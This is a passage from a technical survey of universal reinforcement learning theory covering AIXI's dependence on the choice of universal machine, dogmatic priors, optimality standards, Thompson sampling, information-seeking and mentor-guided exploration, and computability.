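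Experiments suggest that people lose a lot of money because they don't see what other actions would have earned. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Responders who reject a positive offer know what they are giving up, but proposers who offer more than necessary don't, because they never see whether a lower offer would have been accepted. Fudenberg and Levine report that the proposers' unknowing losses are three to five times as large as the responders' knowing ones. But subjects usually play only about ten rounds, so some of these losses might disappear with more practice.

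In games, false beliefs can persist however patient the players are. Fudenberg and Levine show that very patient players experiment enough to learn what happens when they themselves depart from the usual course of play. But they can still hold false beliefs about situations two or more departures away, because these situations arise so rarely that it is hardly worth experimenting in them.

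## How much depends on the choice of prior

The agent that never tried the unknown arm would have tried it if its prior had given the arm better odds. AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and there are infinitely many. Changing the machine shifts a predictor's error bound by a constant, but it can change every action an agent takes.

### What the constant hides

Let U and V be universal machines, and let c be the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate V. Putting this program in front of the shortest program for a string x on V gives a program for x on U, so

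K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

Exchanging the machines gives a bound in the other direction. This is the invariance theorem. For the universal prior, it implies that M_U(x) is at least 2^(−c) · M_V(x) for every x. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice in the field, which is to treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every machine.

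The constant c can be larger than any data set the predictor will ever receive. Suppose a deterministic sequence has a complexity of 100 bits on V, and c is 10,000 bits. The bound on the number of wrong guesses is 138 for a predictor that uses V and about 14,000 for one that uses U. If the predictor receives only 10,000 symbols, the second bound is larger than the number of guesses and guarantees nothing. Hutter accepts that forecasts for sequences shorter than a typical imitation program can be arbitrary.

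Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a drastic example. An ordinary universal machine gives the record s of a million coin tosses a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if its program is 0, and if its program starts with 1, it runs the rest on the ordinary machine. This second machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability above 1/2.

The same trick can spoil a forecast. Suppose the program 0 prints a thousand 1s followed by endless 0s. After seeing a thousand 1s, a predictor that uses this machine gives a 0 a probability above 1/2. If another 1 follows, the predictor eliminates that program, and its forecasts from then on exactly match those of the ordinary machine. The total log loss is at most one bit higher than the ordinary machine's, because this machine gives every string at least half the probability that the ordinary machine does.

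### The dogmatic prior

When an agent's actions determine what it sees, further observations are not guaranteed to correct a bad prior. Leike and Hutter show this with a universal prior they call dogmatic, which can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however poor.

They start with any universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first action that departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 in that cycle and in every later one. A program can imitate ν because π is computable, so ν is already among AIXI's hypotheses. The dogmatic prior only raises its weight. The new mixture is

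ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. It is still universal, because every hypothesis keeps at least ε/2 of its old weight.

For ε = 0.1, the two parts have weights of 0.5 and 0.05, or 0.91 and 0.09 after rescaling. While the agent follows π, both parts give every percept the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves these weights unchanged. The agent still learns about its surroundings, because ξ's predictions adjust to experience and ν's predictions match them. But it never receives evidence about whether ν's punishment is real.

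Suppose that ξ currently values π at 0.3, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible value.

| Next action | Value under ν (weight 0.91) | Value under ξ (weight 0.09) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow π | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Depart from π | 0 | At most 1 | At most 0.09 |

The agent therefore follows π, and it will do so whenever the value of π under ξ is more than 0.1. A single departure from π could refute ν, since any later reward above 0 would be impossible under ν. The agent does not depart, because it expects that doing so would lose it almost all future reward.

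In the bandit example, a more patient agent tried the unknown arm because one bad round reduced its total reward only slightly. Patience does not help here, because departing from π puts all later rewards at risk. Looking further ahead therefore raises the possible loss along with the possible gain, and the comparison between 0.09 and 0.1 is the same for every discount function.

Evidence about other agents does not help either. Suppose the agent reads that a thousand other agents departed from π and prospered. Since ν copies ξ's percepts, it gives those reports the same probability as ξ does, and its weight stays at 0.91.

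Leike and Hutter apply the result to tasks that one might expect AIXI to master. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm that pays something on average. In an MDP, it can keep AIXI in any loop with a positive average reward. In sequence prediction, it can keep AIXI on a policy π that guesses only every third bit correctly, so AIXI earns 1/3 per cycle, while random guessing would earn 1/2.

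AIXI does learn to predict if it considers only the next reward. Once such an agent is nearly certain that π's next guess is wrong, it expects almost no reward from following π, so it risks almost nothing by trying the other guess.

Leike later gave a variant in which each hypothesis has its own punishing twin. The twins receive a share 1 − ε of the weight, so for ε = 0.1 they get 0.9 and the original hypotheses get 0.1. A suitable reweighting can make any Bayesian agent dogmatic, not only AIXI, if its hypotheses include environments where some mistakes are permanent.

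### Why a predictor would lose only a few bits

Suppose a predictor of a passive sequence uses a mixture that gives ξ a weight of only 0.05, as in the dogmatic prior, and some false hypothesis a weight of 0.5. By dominance, the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of ξ by at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, however long the sequence is. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound on the excess loss rises from 100 bits to 104.3.

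In sequence prediction, any false hypothesis does no harm if its forecasts agree with those of ξ, and it loses weight as more symbols arrive if its forecasts are worse. The dogmatic environment ν, however, disagrees with ξ only about what happens after the agent departs from π, so an agent that always follows π never sees the percepts that would reduce ν's weight.

The bound of 4.3 bits also applies to the dogmatic agent's forecasts of its own percepts, but it does not limit the reward the agent loses. If π earns 0.2 per cycle and another policy would earn 1, the agent loses 0.8 per cycle, a loss that reaches 800 after a thousand cycles and keeps growing. Young notes that such bad decisions do not contradict the theorems about prediction.

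### The indifference prior

A different prior leaves AIXI with no preference among its actions when the agent has a finite lifetime of m cycles. Leike and Hutter construct this prior by modifying an ordinary universal machine to read m extra bits, one for each cycle, before each program. In the simplest case, the agent has two actions, and if the bit for a cycle is 1, the machine passes the program the action the agent did not choose.

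Under the prior, each extra bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the program receives each action with probability 1/2 whichever action the agent chooses. In the earlier example with three programs and one cycle to go, Left had an expected reward of 1/2 and Right 1/4. With the swap, each has an expected reward of 3/8. Experience does not help, because every cycle has its own bit. All policies have the same expected total reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

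This prior is built for a fixed lifetime of m cycles. If the agent lives longer, its later actions reach the program unchanged, and the proof no longer applies.

For finite lifetimes, the dogmatic prior gives the stronger result that every policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior. There are then only finitely many possible histories, and ξ gives π a positive value after each of them. Choosing ε below the smallest of these values ensures that AIXI never departs from π.

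### Intelligence on a scale that depends on the machine

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They score a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V_ν^π.

When values range from 0 to 1, every agent's score lies strictly between 0 and 1 because heaven and hell both have positive weight. An agent's score is the sum V_ξ^π, so AIXI ranks first by definition, as it did in Hutter's earlier order of intelligence. This ranking holds only if the agent and the scale use the same prior.

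Leike and Hutter show how badly AIXI can score when the scale is based on a different machine. They construct a mixture that gives weight 0.001 to ξ and 0.999 to an environment in which AIXI's first action under ξ leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. This mixture is also universal. On its scale, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

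On a fixed scale, the lowest score belongs to an agent that minimises expected reward. A computable policy can come arbitrarily close to this score by storing enough of that agent's first actions, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow the policy. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is also a scale on which it scores almost as high as the best agent.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

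A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion uses no weights, so it seems not to depend on the prior. Hutter proved that AIXI meets it and regarded it as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy meets it in the class of all computable environments.

Their proof gives each policy what they call buddy environments, which give high reward to that policy and low reward to competing ones. Suppose that a policy σ does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history that both can reach. The buddy environment for π reproduces the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one π takes and 0 forever otherwise. So π does better than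 σ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

One computable environment gives endless reward to a chess player who resigns on her first move and nothing to anyone who plays on. So no strategy that plays on is at least as good as hers in every environment. An environment that rewards a policy π in this way, called a buddy environment, is computable even if π is not, because it needs only one finite history and one action.

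Hutter had also proved that AIXI has a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality, which allows gains in some environments to outweigh losses in others, weighted by the prior. This amounts to having the highest Legg–Hutter score, so it depends on the choice of universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still listed Pareto optimality among AIXI's "nice optimality results" in 2025, although the player who resigns is also Pareto optimal.

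### The search for a natural machine

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* says that the constant in the invariance theorem is of reasonable size for reasonable machines. If mathematicians could define "reasonable", they might exclude the bad priors. In 2009 Hutter called identifying natural machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

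Müller tried to tell natural universal machines from odd ones by how easily other machines imitate them. In his example, an odd machine behaves like an ordinary one after reading a single 1, but the ordinary one must read about a million particular bits to behave like the odd one. Since input can make one machine behave like another, feeding random bits to a universal machine produces a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares could serve as the machines' weights, and odd machines would get small ones.

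Müller proved that no such shares exist for the set of all machines. He constructed an endless chain of machines in which the probability of moving from each machine to the next approaches 1 so quickly that the walk has a positive chance of following the chain forever. Some smaller sets of machines do have fixed shares, but renaming the output strings turns any such set into another that is equally good, and the mathematics does not determine which string should stand for which object. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. That conclusion goes beyond his theorem, which concerns one particular random walk, but the renaming problem does not depend on the details of the walk.

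Averaging over all universal machines does not avoid the choice of machine. Young proves that any such average is the universal prior of some machine and that every universal prior is such an average, so choosing weights for the machines is equivalent to choosing a machine.

A more modest proposal is to fix a reference machine and accept another machine only if each can simulate the other with a short program. The program lengths below combine Müller's example with the bounds in Leike's thesis.

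| Unusual machine | Bits the reference machine needs to imitate it | Bits it needs to imitate the reference machine |
|---|---|---|
| Müller's machine with a million random bits | About 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Indifference prior for m cycles | Few, if m has a short description | m |
| Dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 | Few, if π has a short description | 4 |

The test excludes Müller's machine and, for long lifetimes, the indifference prior. It does not exclude a dogmatic prior for a simple policy such as doing nothing, because both programs can be short. Leike and Hutter point out that the proposal also leaves open which reference machine to use.

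The objection that the priors are contrived still has some merit, because a dogmatic machine has to give one strange environment ten times the weight of ξ, which nobody would do by accident. The theorems show only that some universal priors are disastrous and leave open whether typical ones are. But any defence of AIXI must depend on choosing a good machine, since universality alone does not guarantee good behaviour.

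### Starting from what is already known

Another reply is to measure simplicity relative to what the predictor already knows, instead of seeking an absolute standard. Hutter suggested in 2007 that this background knowledge could go on an extra input tape, so that hypotheses count as simple if they are easy to describe given the tape. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, develop this into what they call an information vantage point. Their universal machine can consult a store q of everything already available, such as a snapshot of the web. A program can then point to the text of *Hamlet* with a short command instead of containing it. If a better programming language exists, q contains an interpreter for it, so the choice of the original machine matters less.

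They prove that a rival predictor with code p can beat the universal one, in total log loss, by at most a constant plus the information p contains about the data beyond what is in q. A predictor with next year's share prices in its code would easily beat the universal one at predicting them, but nobody can write that code today. Longer code alone gives the rival no advantage. Code that ends in endless random bits has infinite complexity but may contain almost no information about the data.

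This is a good answer for prediction, where a forecaster mainly needs to know that no method he could have used would have done much better. But the theorem does not cover lost reward. The dogmatic construction works with any universal mixture, including one that can consult q. However much q contains, the resulting agent has no percepts of its own that test the punishment.

### Optimal by construction

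In 2009, Hutter also considered avoiding the problem by regarding AIXI as optimal by construction, in the same sense as Gittins's solution to the bandit problem. He called this an "easy way out". Theorems that compare AIXI with AIμ would then measure how much harder it is to act when μ is unknown, rather than test whether AIXI is optimal. Genewein and colleagues took a similar position in 2026, writing that AIXI is optimal in the precise sense that it has the highest expected reward under the universal prior.

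The comparison with Gittins works for planning. His index gives the best policy for whatever beliefs the player has about the arms, so wrong beliefs are not a flaw in the index. But Hutter offered AIXI as a theory that also supplies the beliefs. If optimality means only the highest expected reward under the agent's own prior, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior that makes it always do nothing is as optimal as any other. Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but they conclude that it is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

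## Which guarantees an agent in an unknown environment can have

Maximizing expected reward under its own prior guarantees an agent little, so Hutter and others compared agents with AIμ, which knows the environment, and looked for results that hold in every environment of a class. The standards they proposed differ mainly in which mistakes an agent can make and still meet them.

### What each standard forgives

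The gap after history h is V*_μ(h) − V^π_μ(h), the best value attainable from h onwards in environment μ minus the value of the agent's policy π from there. Values lie between 0 and 1. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if the gap approaches zero in every one of them, with probability 1 if chance is involved. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the average gap over all cycles so far to approach zero. Optimality in mean, which Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) use in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, requires the expected gap to approach zero.

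All three standards measure the gap between the agent's policy and the best policy from the history the agent has already reached, so they don't penalize earlier irreversible mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent counts as optimal even in a hell it cannot escape, because no policy could do better there. Regret is stricter. It is the highest expected total reward that any policy could have earned in the first m cycles, minus the expected total reward of the agent's policy. If an agent's first action leads to hell when another would have led to heaven, its regret includes the reward it lost by that choice.

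| Standard | What must approach zero | Agent in hell |
|---|---|---|
| Self-optimising | Shortfall in average reward since the first cycle | Fails, with a shortfall of 1 |
| Sublinear regret | Regret divided by the number of cycles | Fails, with a regret of m |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | Gap | Passes |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | Average gap so far | Passes |
| Optimality in mean | Expected gap | Passes |

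The three forgiving standards also differ. Suppose one slot-machine arm always pays 1, another always pays 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The gap is then at least 0.1 whenever the agent is certain to pull the bad arm next.

| When the agent pulls the bad arm | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| In cycles 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | No | No | Yes |
| With probability 1/t in cycle t, decided afresh each time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
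| The same, but always twice in a row | No | Yes | Yes |

An agent that follows the fixed schedule makes only 20 bad pulls in the first million cycles, but the gap returns to at least 0.1 each time. The agent that decides afresh before each pull also pulls the bad arm infinitely often, but its chance of doing so is only 1/t each time, so the gap shrinks to zero. If it instead always pulls the bad arm twice in a row, the second pull is certain once it has made the first, so the gap keeps returning to at least 0.1, though less and less often.

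### When a Bayesian agent is good enough

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising in a class of environments, then so is the Bayes-optimal policy for any mixture that gives every environment in the class a positive weight.

The proof assumes that some policy σ comes within Δ of the informed agent's value in every environment of the class. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average value, so its weighted average shortfall is at most that of σ, and therefore at most Δ. Because no shortfall is negative, the true environment's weight w times the shortfall there is also at most Δ, so that shortfall is at most Δ/w. For example, if σ falls short by at most 0.001 per cycle and w is 0.01, the Bayes-optimal policy falls short by at most 0.1 per cycle. As the lifetime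 grows, Δ approaches zero while w stays the same, so Δ/w also approaches zero.

Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic MDPs, which he defines as those where some policy visits every state infinitely often. A simple self-optimising policy for a lifetime of m cycles acts at random for about m^(2/3) cycles, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. With a million cycles, it explores for about 10,000, or 1 per cent. The error of the estimates is proportional to 1/√10,000, which is also 1 per cent. Exploring for longer would improve the estimates but forgo more reward.

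With discounting, Hutter's result for ergodic MDPs requires the effective horizon to grow without limit. Weights of 1/k² satisfy this condition, but geometric discounting does not. In the bandit whose unknown arm has a 10 per cent chance of being better, the Bayesian agent never tries that arm with a discount factor of 0.9, but tries it in cycle 26 with weights of 1/k². Until then, waiting another cycle reduces the expected loss from a failed try by more than it reduces the expected gain from a successful one.

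No policy is self-optimising in all computable environments, because these include both versions of heaven and hell. The theorem therefore does not show that AIXI is self-optimising in all of them.

### Why AIXI fails the weaker standard too

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was at least weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 and published a further analysis in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key to his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

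*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of a Bayesian agent that explores at first and then stops. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown cycle i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that action 1 never gives a reward, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting cycle i = 0, 1, 2, .... Its discount factor is 0.9.

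In cycle 0, action 1 has a 1/4 chance of giving a reward. Trying it once and returning to action 0 if it fails is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, while always taking action 0 is worth 0.5. The agent should therefore explore early. But suppose it tries action 1 in cycle 100 and gets nothing. The probability that action 1 never gives a reward is now 102/103. Another try is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from action 0, so the agent never tries action 1 again. If action 1 starts giving rewards in cycle 1,000, the agent loses half the available reward from then on.

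### Which kinds of optimality are attainable

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal across all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. Suppose that going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of down moves. There is then another computable environment that looks the same to this agent, but where a long enough run of down moves makes every later down move give a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this, so the gap between its value and the optimal value stays at 1/4 or more.

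Weak optimality is possible with geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's agent goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. In cycle k, it has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log k cycles. If the logarithm is natural, the agent explores for only about a hundred of its first million cycles. But the bursts never stop and keep getting longer, so they eventually include every sequence of actions that spans the effective horizon. Lattimore and Hutter expect that adding similar bursts to AIXI would make it weakly optimal too.

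For some discount functions, no policy is weakly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), where half of the weight remaining in cycle t lies beyond about cycle 2t. In some environments, the agent can reach a large reward only by taking bad actions from cycle t to cycle 2t. An agent that keeps making such long searches loses too much reward even on average, but one that stops may miss the large reward. A fast-growing horizon helps in ergodic MDPs, but it can make even weak optimality unattainable in the larger class of environments.

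### Thompson sampling

Leike and colleagues studied an agent that takes its beliefs from Bayes' rule but does not maximise expected reward under them. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities given by the current posterior.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the posterior with everything observed, and draw again.

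In the 10 per cent bandit, the agent has a 10 per cent chance at each draw of picking the hypothesis that the unknown arm pays 1. Otherwise it plays the known arm, learns nothing about the unknown one, and has the same 10 per cent chance at the next draw. The probability that it still hasn't tried the unknown arm after n draws is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35 per cent after 10 draws and 1 per cent after 44. The agent therefore eventually tries the unknown arm with probability 1. If that arm pays 1, the agent rules out the other hypothesis and keeps playing it.

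Unlike the Bayes-optimal agent, a Thompson sampler does not weigh the reward lost by exploring against the expected benefit. If its effective horizon is 44 cycles, as it was for a discount factor of 0.9 and a share of 1 per cent, it plays the known arm for nine horizons on average, or 396 cycles, before trying the other. If the unknown arm then gives a reward of 0, the agent keeps playing it until the horizon ends and loses 44 × 0.6 = 26.4 in total, although one try would have been enough to learn the arm's reward.

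Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment, whatever the discount function. The posterior probability of the true environment does not approach zero, so the agent always has a chance of drawing it and following its best policy. An environment that wrongly predicts more reward loses posterior probability when the agent draws it and follows its best policy. In the long run, the agent almost always draws environments whose best policies are nearly optimal in the true one.

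Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, for the same reason as the agent that always pulled the bad arm twice. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the agent can find a hidden reward only by taking two unrewarded actions in a row. After the first, it is committed to the second, even if turning back would be better. At a discount factor of 0.9, its value is then at least 0.045 below the optimal value, and this happens infinitely often.

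An agent that behaves well in the long run can also lose a lot of reward early on. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 0.99, one of 1,000 others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent always plays the 0.99 arm and loses 10 over 1,000 cycles compared with an agent that knows the best arm. Leike and colleagues estimate that the Thompson sampler loses about 500, because it tries half the other arms on average before finding the best one. However, the Bayes-optimal agent's loss keeps growing, so it eventually exceeds the Thompson sampler's.

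### Exploring for information

BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore and Hutter introduced and Leike later revised, explores in order to learn. It calculates its expected information gain, the expected relative entropy between its future posterior and its present one. If the best exploratory policy over the next effective horizon has an expected gain above a threshold, which falls towards zero over time, the agent follows that policy. Otherwise it maximises expected reward, as AIXI does.

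In the 10 per cent bandit, one try of the unknown arm removes all uncertainty and has an expected information gain of 0.47 bits. BayesExp therefore tries the arm once its threshold falls below 0.47 bits, even though the try lowers its expected reward. After that, it never explores again. In larger classes, exploration becomes rare if the prior has finite entropy, because the total information to gain is then finite. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

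A Thompson sampler tries only policies that would be best in some possible environment, so it may never learn what other policies would do, whereas BayesExp investigates anything it is uncertain about, including actions it already knows cannot be the best.

Leike and colleagues left open whether a randomised policy could be strongly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) showed in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that one can, using an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its effective horizon is bounded, as it is with geometric discounting. In each cycle, it explores with a probability that depends on the expected information gain over periods of different lengths. This probability approaches zero, so the gap does too, as it did for the agent that decided afresh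 whether to pull the bad arm.

### Regret when mistakes are recoverable

An agent can achieve sublinear regret only if the environment lets it recover from mistakes. Leike and colleagues define recoverability by comparing two agents. One follows the best policy from the start, and the other follows any policy until cycle t and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from cycle t onwards approaches zero as t grows, even for the worst initial policy.

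A policy that is optimal in mean provably has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment, provided that the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret under the same conditions, although the theorem does not give a rate.

Geometric discounting satisfies the conditions on the weights, but it makes recoverability a much stronger requirement. Suppose a lost agent needs 10 cycles without reward to get back to a place where every reward is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, those cycles always contain 65 per cent of the remaining weight, so getting lost does as much harm in cycle 1,000,000 as in cycle 1. Leike and colleagues suggest giving cycle t a weight of e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the effective horizon grow roughly with the square root of t. The 10 cycles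 then contain about 5 per cent of the remaining weight in cycle 10,000 and 0.5 per cent in cycle 1,000,000.

Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret. If it discounts the future, it may accept a reward now that lowers all later rewards, and regret counts those later rewards without discounting.

### The danger of trying everything

In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues argue that in a dangerous world, an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. Their theorem for strong optimality has two premises:

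- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
- There is no heaven in the true environment, meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1.

The conclusion is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps encountering some recognisable situation in which a fixed, computable routine of limited length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For example, the situation might be standing at the edge of a cliff and the routine walking forward.

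The proof first shows that the agent tries every such routine infinitely often. Suppose it stopped after trying a routine n times. Some computable environment behaves like the true one until the agent has tried the routine n + 1 times, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart and has to be optimal in both, so it must try the routine again. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 tries is 0.7 per cent, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

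Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weak optimality, where the dangerous situation must make up a positive share of all cycles. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq face this danger even if there is a heaven.

The word "incapacitated" is an interpretation of the theorem's condition, which is only that destruction has become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity for this to happen, and they compare such an agent to a patient in a mental hospital who is not allowed a pen. But a fence along a cliff would also make a fatal fall inaccessible, and it might limit the agent very little. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against letting such an agent explore where fatal mistakes remain possible, but a weaker argument that the agent can avoid destruction only by losing much of its capacity.

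Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although he knew he might be missing out on a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump. But an agent with a dogmatic prior also stops exploring, and may do so while following a terrible policy, so stopping is not enough to make an agent good.

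### Leaving exploration to someone who knows the traps

Traps make sublinear regret impossible even in a finite class of environments. Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that the agent can restart after each episode. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead lets the agent hand over individual decisions to an adviser who already knows what is dangerous. In heaven and hell, for example, the agent could let the adviser make the first move and take over once it is in heaven.

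Kosoy proves a regret bound for this approach when there are finitely many possible MDPs, each with finitely many states. As Cohen and colleagues describe the method, the adviser must always have some chance of picking the best action, and the agent takes an action in a given state only after seeing the adviser take it there. This rule requires states to recur, so it does not work in environments where every history is new.

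Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee for general computable environments. It defers to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy. Otherwise it maximises expected reward under its beliefs. They prove that if the effective horizon is bounded and the mentor's policy is among Mentee's hypotheses, the probability of deferring approaches zero and Mentee's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's.

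The experiments placed Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 in every later cycle. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor, and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. It can still enter a trap when it acts on its own, because its beliefs about actions the mentor never took may be wrong. Its guarantee is also weaker than asymptotic optimality, because it is relative to the mentor's performance, which may be mediocre.

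### Agents that predict their own values

Except for Kosoy's agent, all these agents plan with explicit models of every computable environment. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces most of this planning by predicting its own behaviour. It has a mixture over environments and a mixture over policies, and it updates the second by observing its own actions. For each possible next action, it estimates the reward it would earn by taking that action and then behaving as it predicts it will. It then chooses the action with the highest estimate, so the method resembles policy iteration.

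According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (February 2026), the original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relied on unjustified assumptions. The paper repairs the result by making the agent choose a random action in a small, fixed share of cycles. The gap between the agent's performance and optimal performance then eventually stays below a tolerance ε that depends on this share. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the environment and the agent's own policy.

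The paper also introduces AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which predicts the return from each action without a model of the environment. The return is the discounted reward over the next H cycles, and AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted return. Its predictor is a Bayesian mixture, like Solomonoff's, but the hypotheses are about returns instead of percepts.

The return from an action is known only H cycles later. AIQI therefore records returns in its history only once every N cycles, with N at least H, so that every recorded return is complete when it makes its next prediction. It uses N separate predictors in turn, each starting this schedule in a different cycle.

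For any ε above zero, suitable settings ensure that AIQI's gap eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.1, AIQI meets the theorem's conditions if it acts at random in one cycle in 1,000, predicts returns over 66 cycles, rounds them to 1,000 levels, and records one every 104 cycles. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this for ε below 1/4. AIQI can because it never stops exploring, but its random actions continue to reduce its return.

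The theorem assumes a grain of truth, meaning that each of AIQI's predictors must include the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy, which itself depends on the predictors. If several AIQI agents interact and each meets this condition, every agent's policy eventually comes within ε of a best response to the others, so they approach an approximate Nash equilibrium.

AIQI is less able than AIXI to learn from watching others. Suppose a reward requires action 1 followed by action 2, and AIQI observes someone who never takes action 2 after action 1. Its predictor learns that action 1 leads to no reward, which is true for that person but not under the best policy. AIXI's hypotheses describe the environment itself, so it can work out what a different second action would do. The paper proves that after watching another policy, AIQI can fail to act well even when some policy would succeed.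 By Hutter's 2002 theorem, AIXI would also succeed in such cases.

Fixed random exploration is also dangerous. If one of two actions is fatal in every cycle and AIQI acts at random in one cycle in 1,000, it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in each cycle from random choices alone. Its chance of surviving 10,000 cycles is then at most 0.7 per cent, even if it has learned which action is fatal.

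## What can be computed, and whether the truth is among the hypotheses

The guarantees so far don't account for how much computation an agent needs. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI exactly, though the predictor is closer to computable than AIXI. Computability also affects which hypotheses an agent can have, because a world that contains another AIXI is as hard to compute as AIXI itself.

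### Approximation from below and in the limit

A number is computable if a program can calculate it to any accuracy. It is approximable from below, or lower-semicomputable, if a program can produce estimates that never decrease and that converge to the number. For example, let h be 1 if a certain program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. We can estimate h by running the program, keeping the estimate at 0 while it runs and raising it to 1 if it stops. The estimate ends up correct, but while it is 0, we can't tell from it whether it will change.

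A number is limit computable if a program can produce estimates that converge to it, even if they rise and fall along the way. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable. The probability that a 1 follows the string x is M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) both grow as a search finds more programs whose output begins with those strings, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall.

| Length of search | M(x) is at least | M(x1) is at least | Estimated chance of a 1 |
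|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| 10,000 steps | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 100,000 steps | 5/16 | 1/8 | 2/5 |

Leike compares such a program to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped. He argues that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer can approach it.

A distribution that can be approximated from below is computable if its probabilities always add up to 1. A lower bound of 0.3 on the probability of a 0 then gives an upper bound of 0.7 on the probability of a 1, and the lower and upper bounds converge as the approximation improves. M's probabilities add up to less than 1, so its bounds may never converge.

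### Where the predictor and the agents stand

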